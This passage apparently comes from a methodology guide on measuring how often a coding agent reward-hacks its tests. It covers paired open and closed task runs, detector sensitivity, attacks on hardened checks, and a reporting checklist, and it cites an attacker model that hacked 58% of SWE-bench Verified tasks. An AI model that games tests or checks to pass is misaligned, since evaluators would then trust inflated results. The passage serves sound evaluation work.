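The team runs each version twice because the tasks are expensive to prepare. A pair of runs, one open and one closed, costs $10. If the differences from two pairs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the rule for repeated runs gives √(60/10), or about 2.4 pairs per task. With two pairs per task and the 18% and 2% used earlier, the standard error of the inflation estimate is 1.9 points. Running 400 tasks once in each version would have cost the same, but the standard error would have been 2.1 points.

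If the agent passes half of the impossible tasks and opens a third of the planted answers, the team will have about 80 known hacks. The team should calculate the detector's sensitivity separately for each kind of hack. Passes on the closed versions serve as the known honest runs. Choosing 100 open passes from both the flagged and unflagged groups lets the team estimate the hacked share with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

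The team should carry out the attacks before running the agent. If the hardened checks are as weak as those Rajan attacked, the attacks will break 23 of the 100, and about 57 of the other 250 will probably be hackable too. The reserve would cover repairing the 23 and attacking about 125 more checks. If some hackable checks remain, the team can still run the evaluation, but the measured inflation will probably be too low.

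A team that only wanted the loophole-free solve rate could instead spend the money on hardening about 530 tasks and running the agent three times on each closed version, which would lower the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.8. But this would leave no money for attacks or reviews, so the team would have to trust its checks without verifying them.

Whatever the mix, readers can only judge the results if the report states:

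- which rate each figure measures, and whether it is a share of runs, passes or tasks;
- how many tasks of each kind there were, where they came from, and how many the evaluator dropped and why;
- how tasks came to be open or closed, and what else changed between the versions, including network access and instructions;
- which model attacked the hardened checks, what it could see, how many attempts it had and how often it succeeded. When Rajan's attacker saw part of the official fix, it could hack 58% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 32% without it;
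- how often the strict checks rejected honest solutions;
- for paired runs, the number of tasks that changed in each direction as well as the gap;
- the number of runs per task, the correlation between them, and whether the standard errors allow for it and for shared repositories;
- the detector's sensitivity and specificity for this agent, with intervals and the number of known runs behind them;
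- an upper limit wherever the count of hacks is zero;
- the canary results, separately from everything else.
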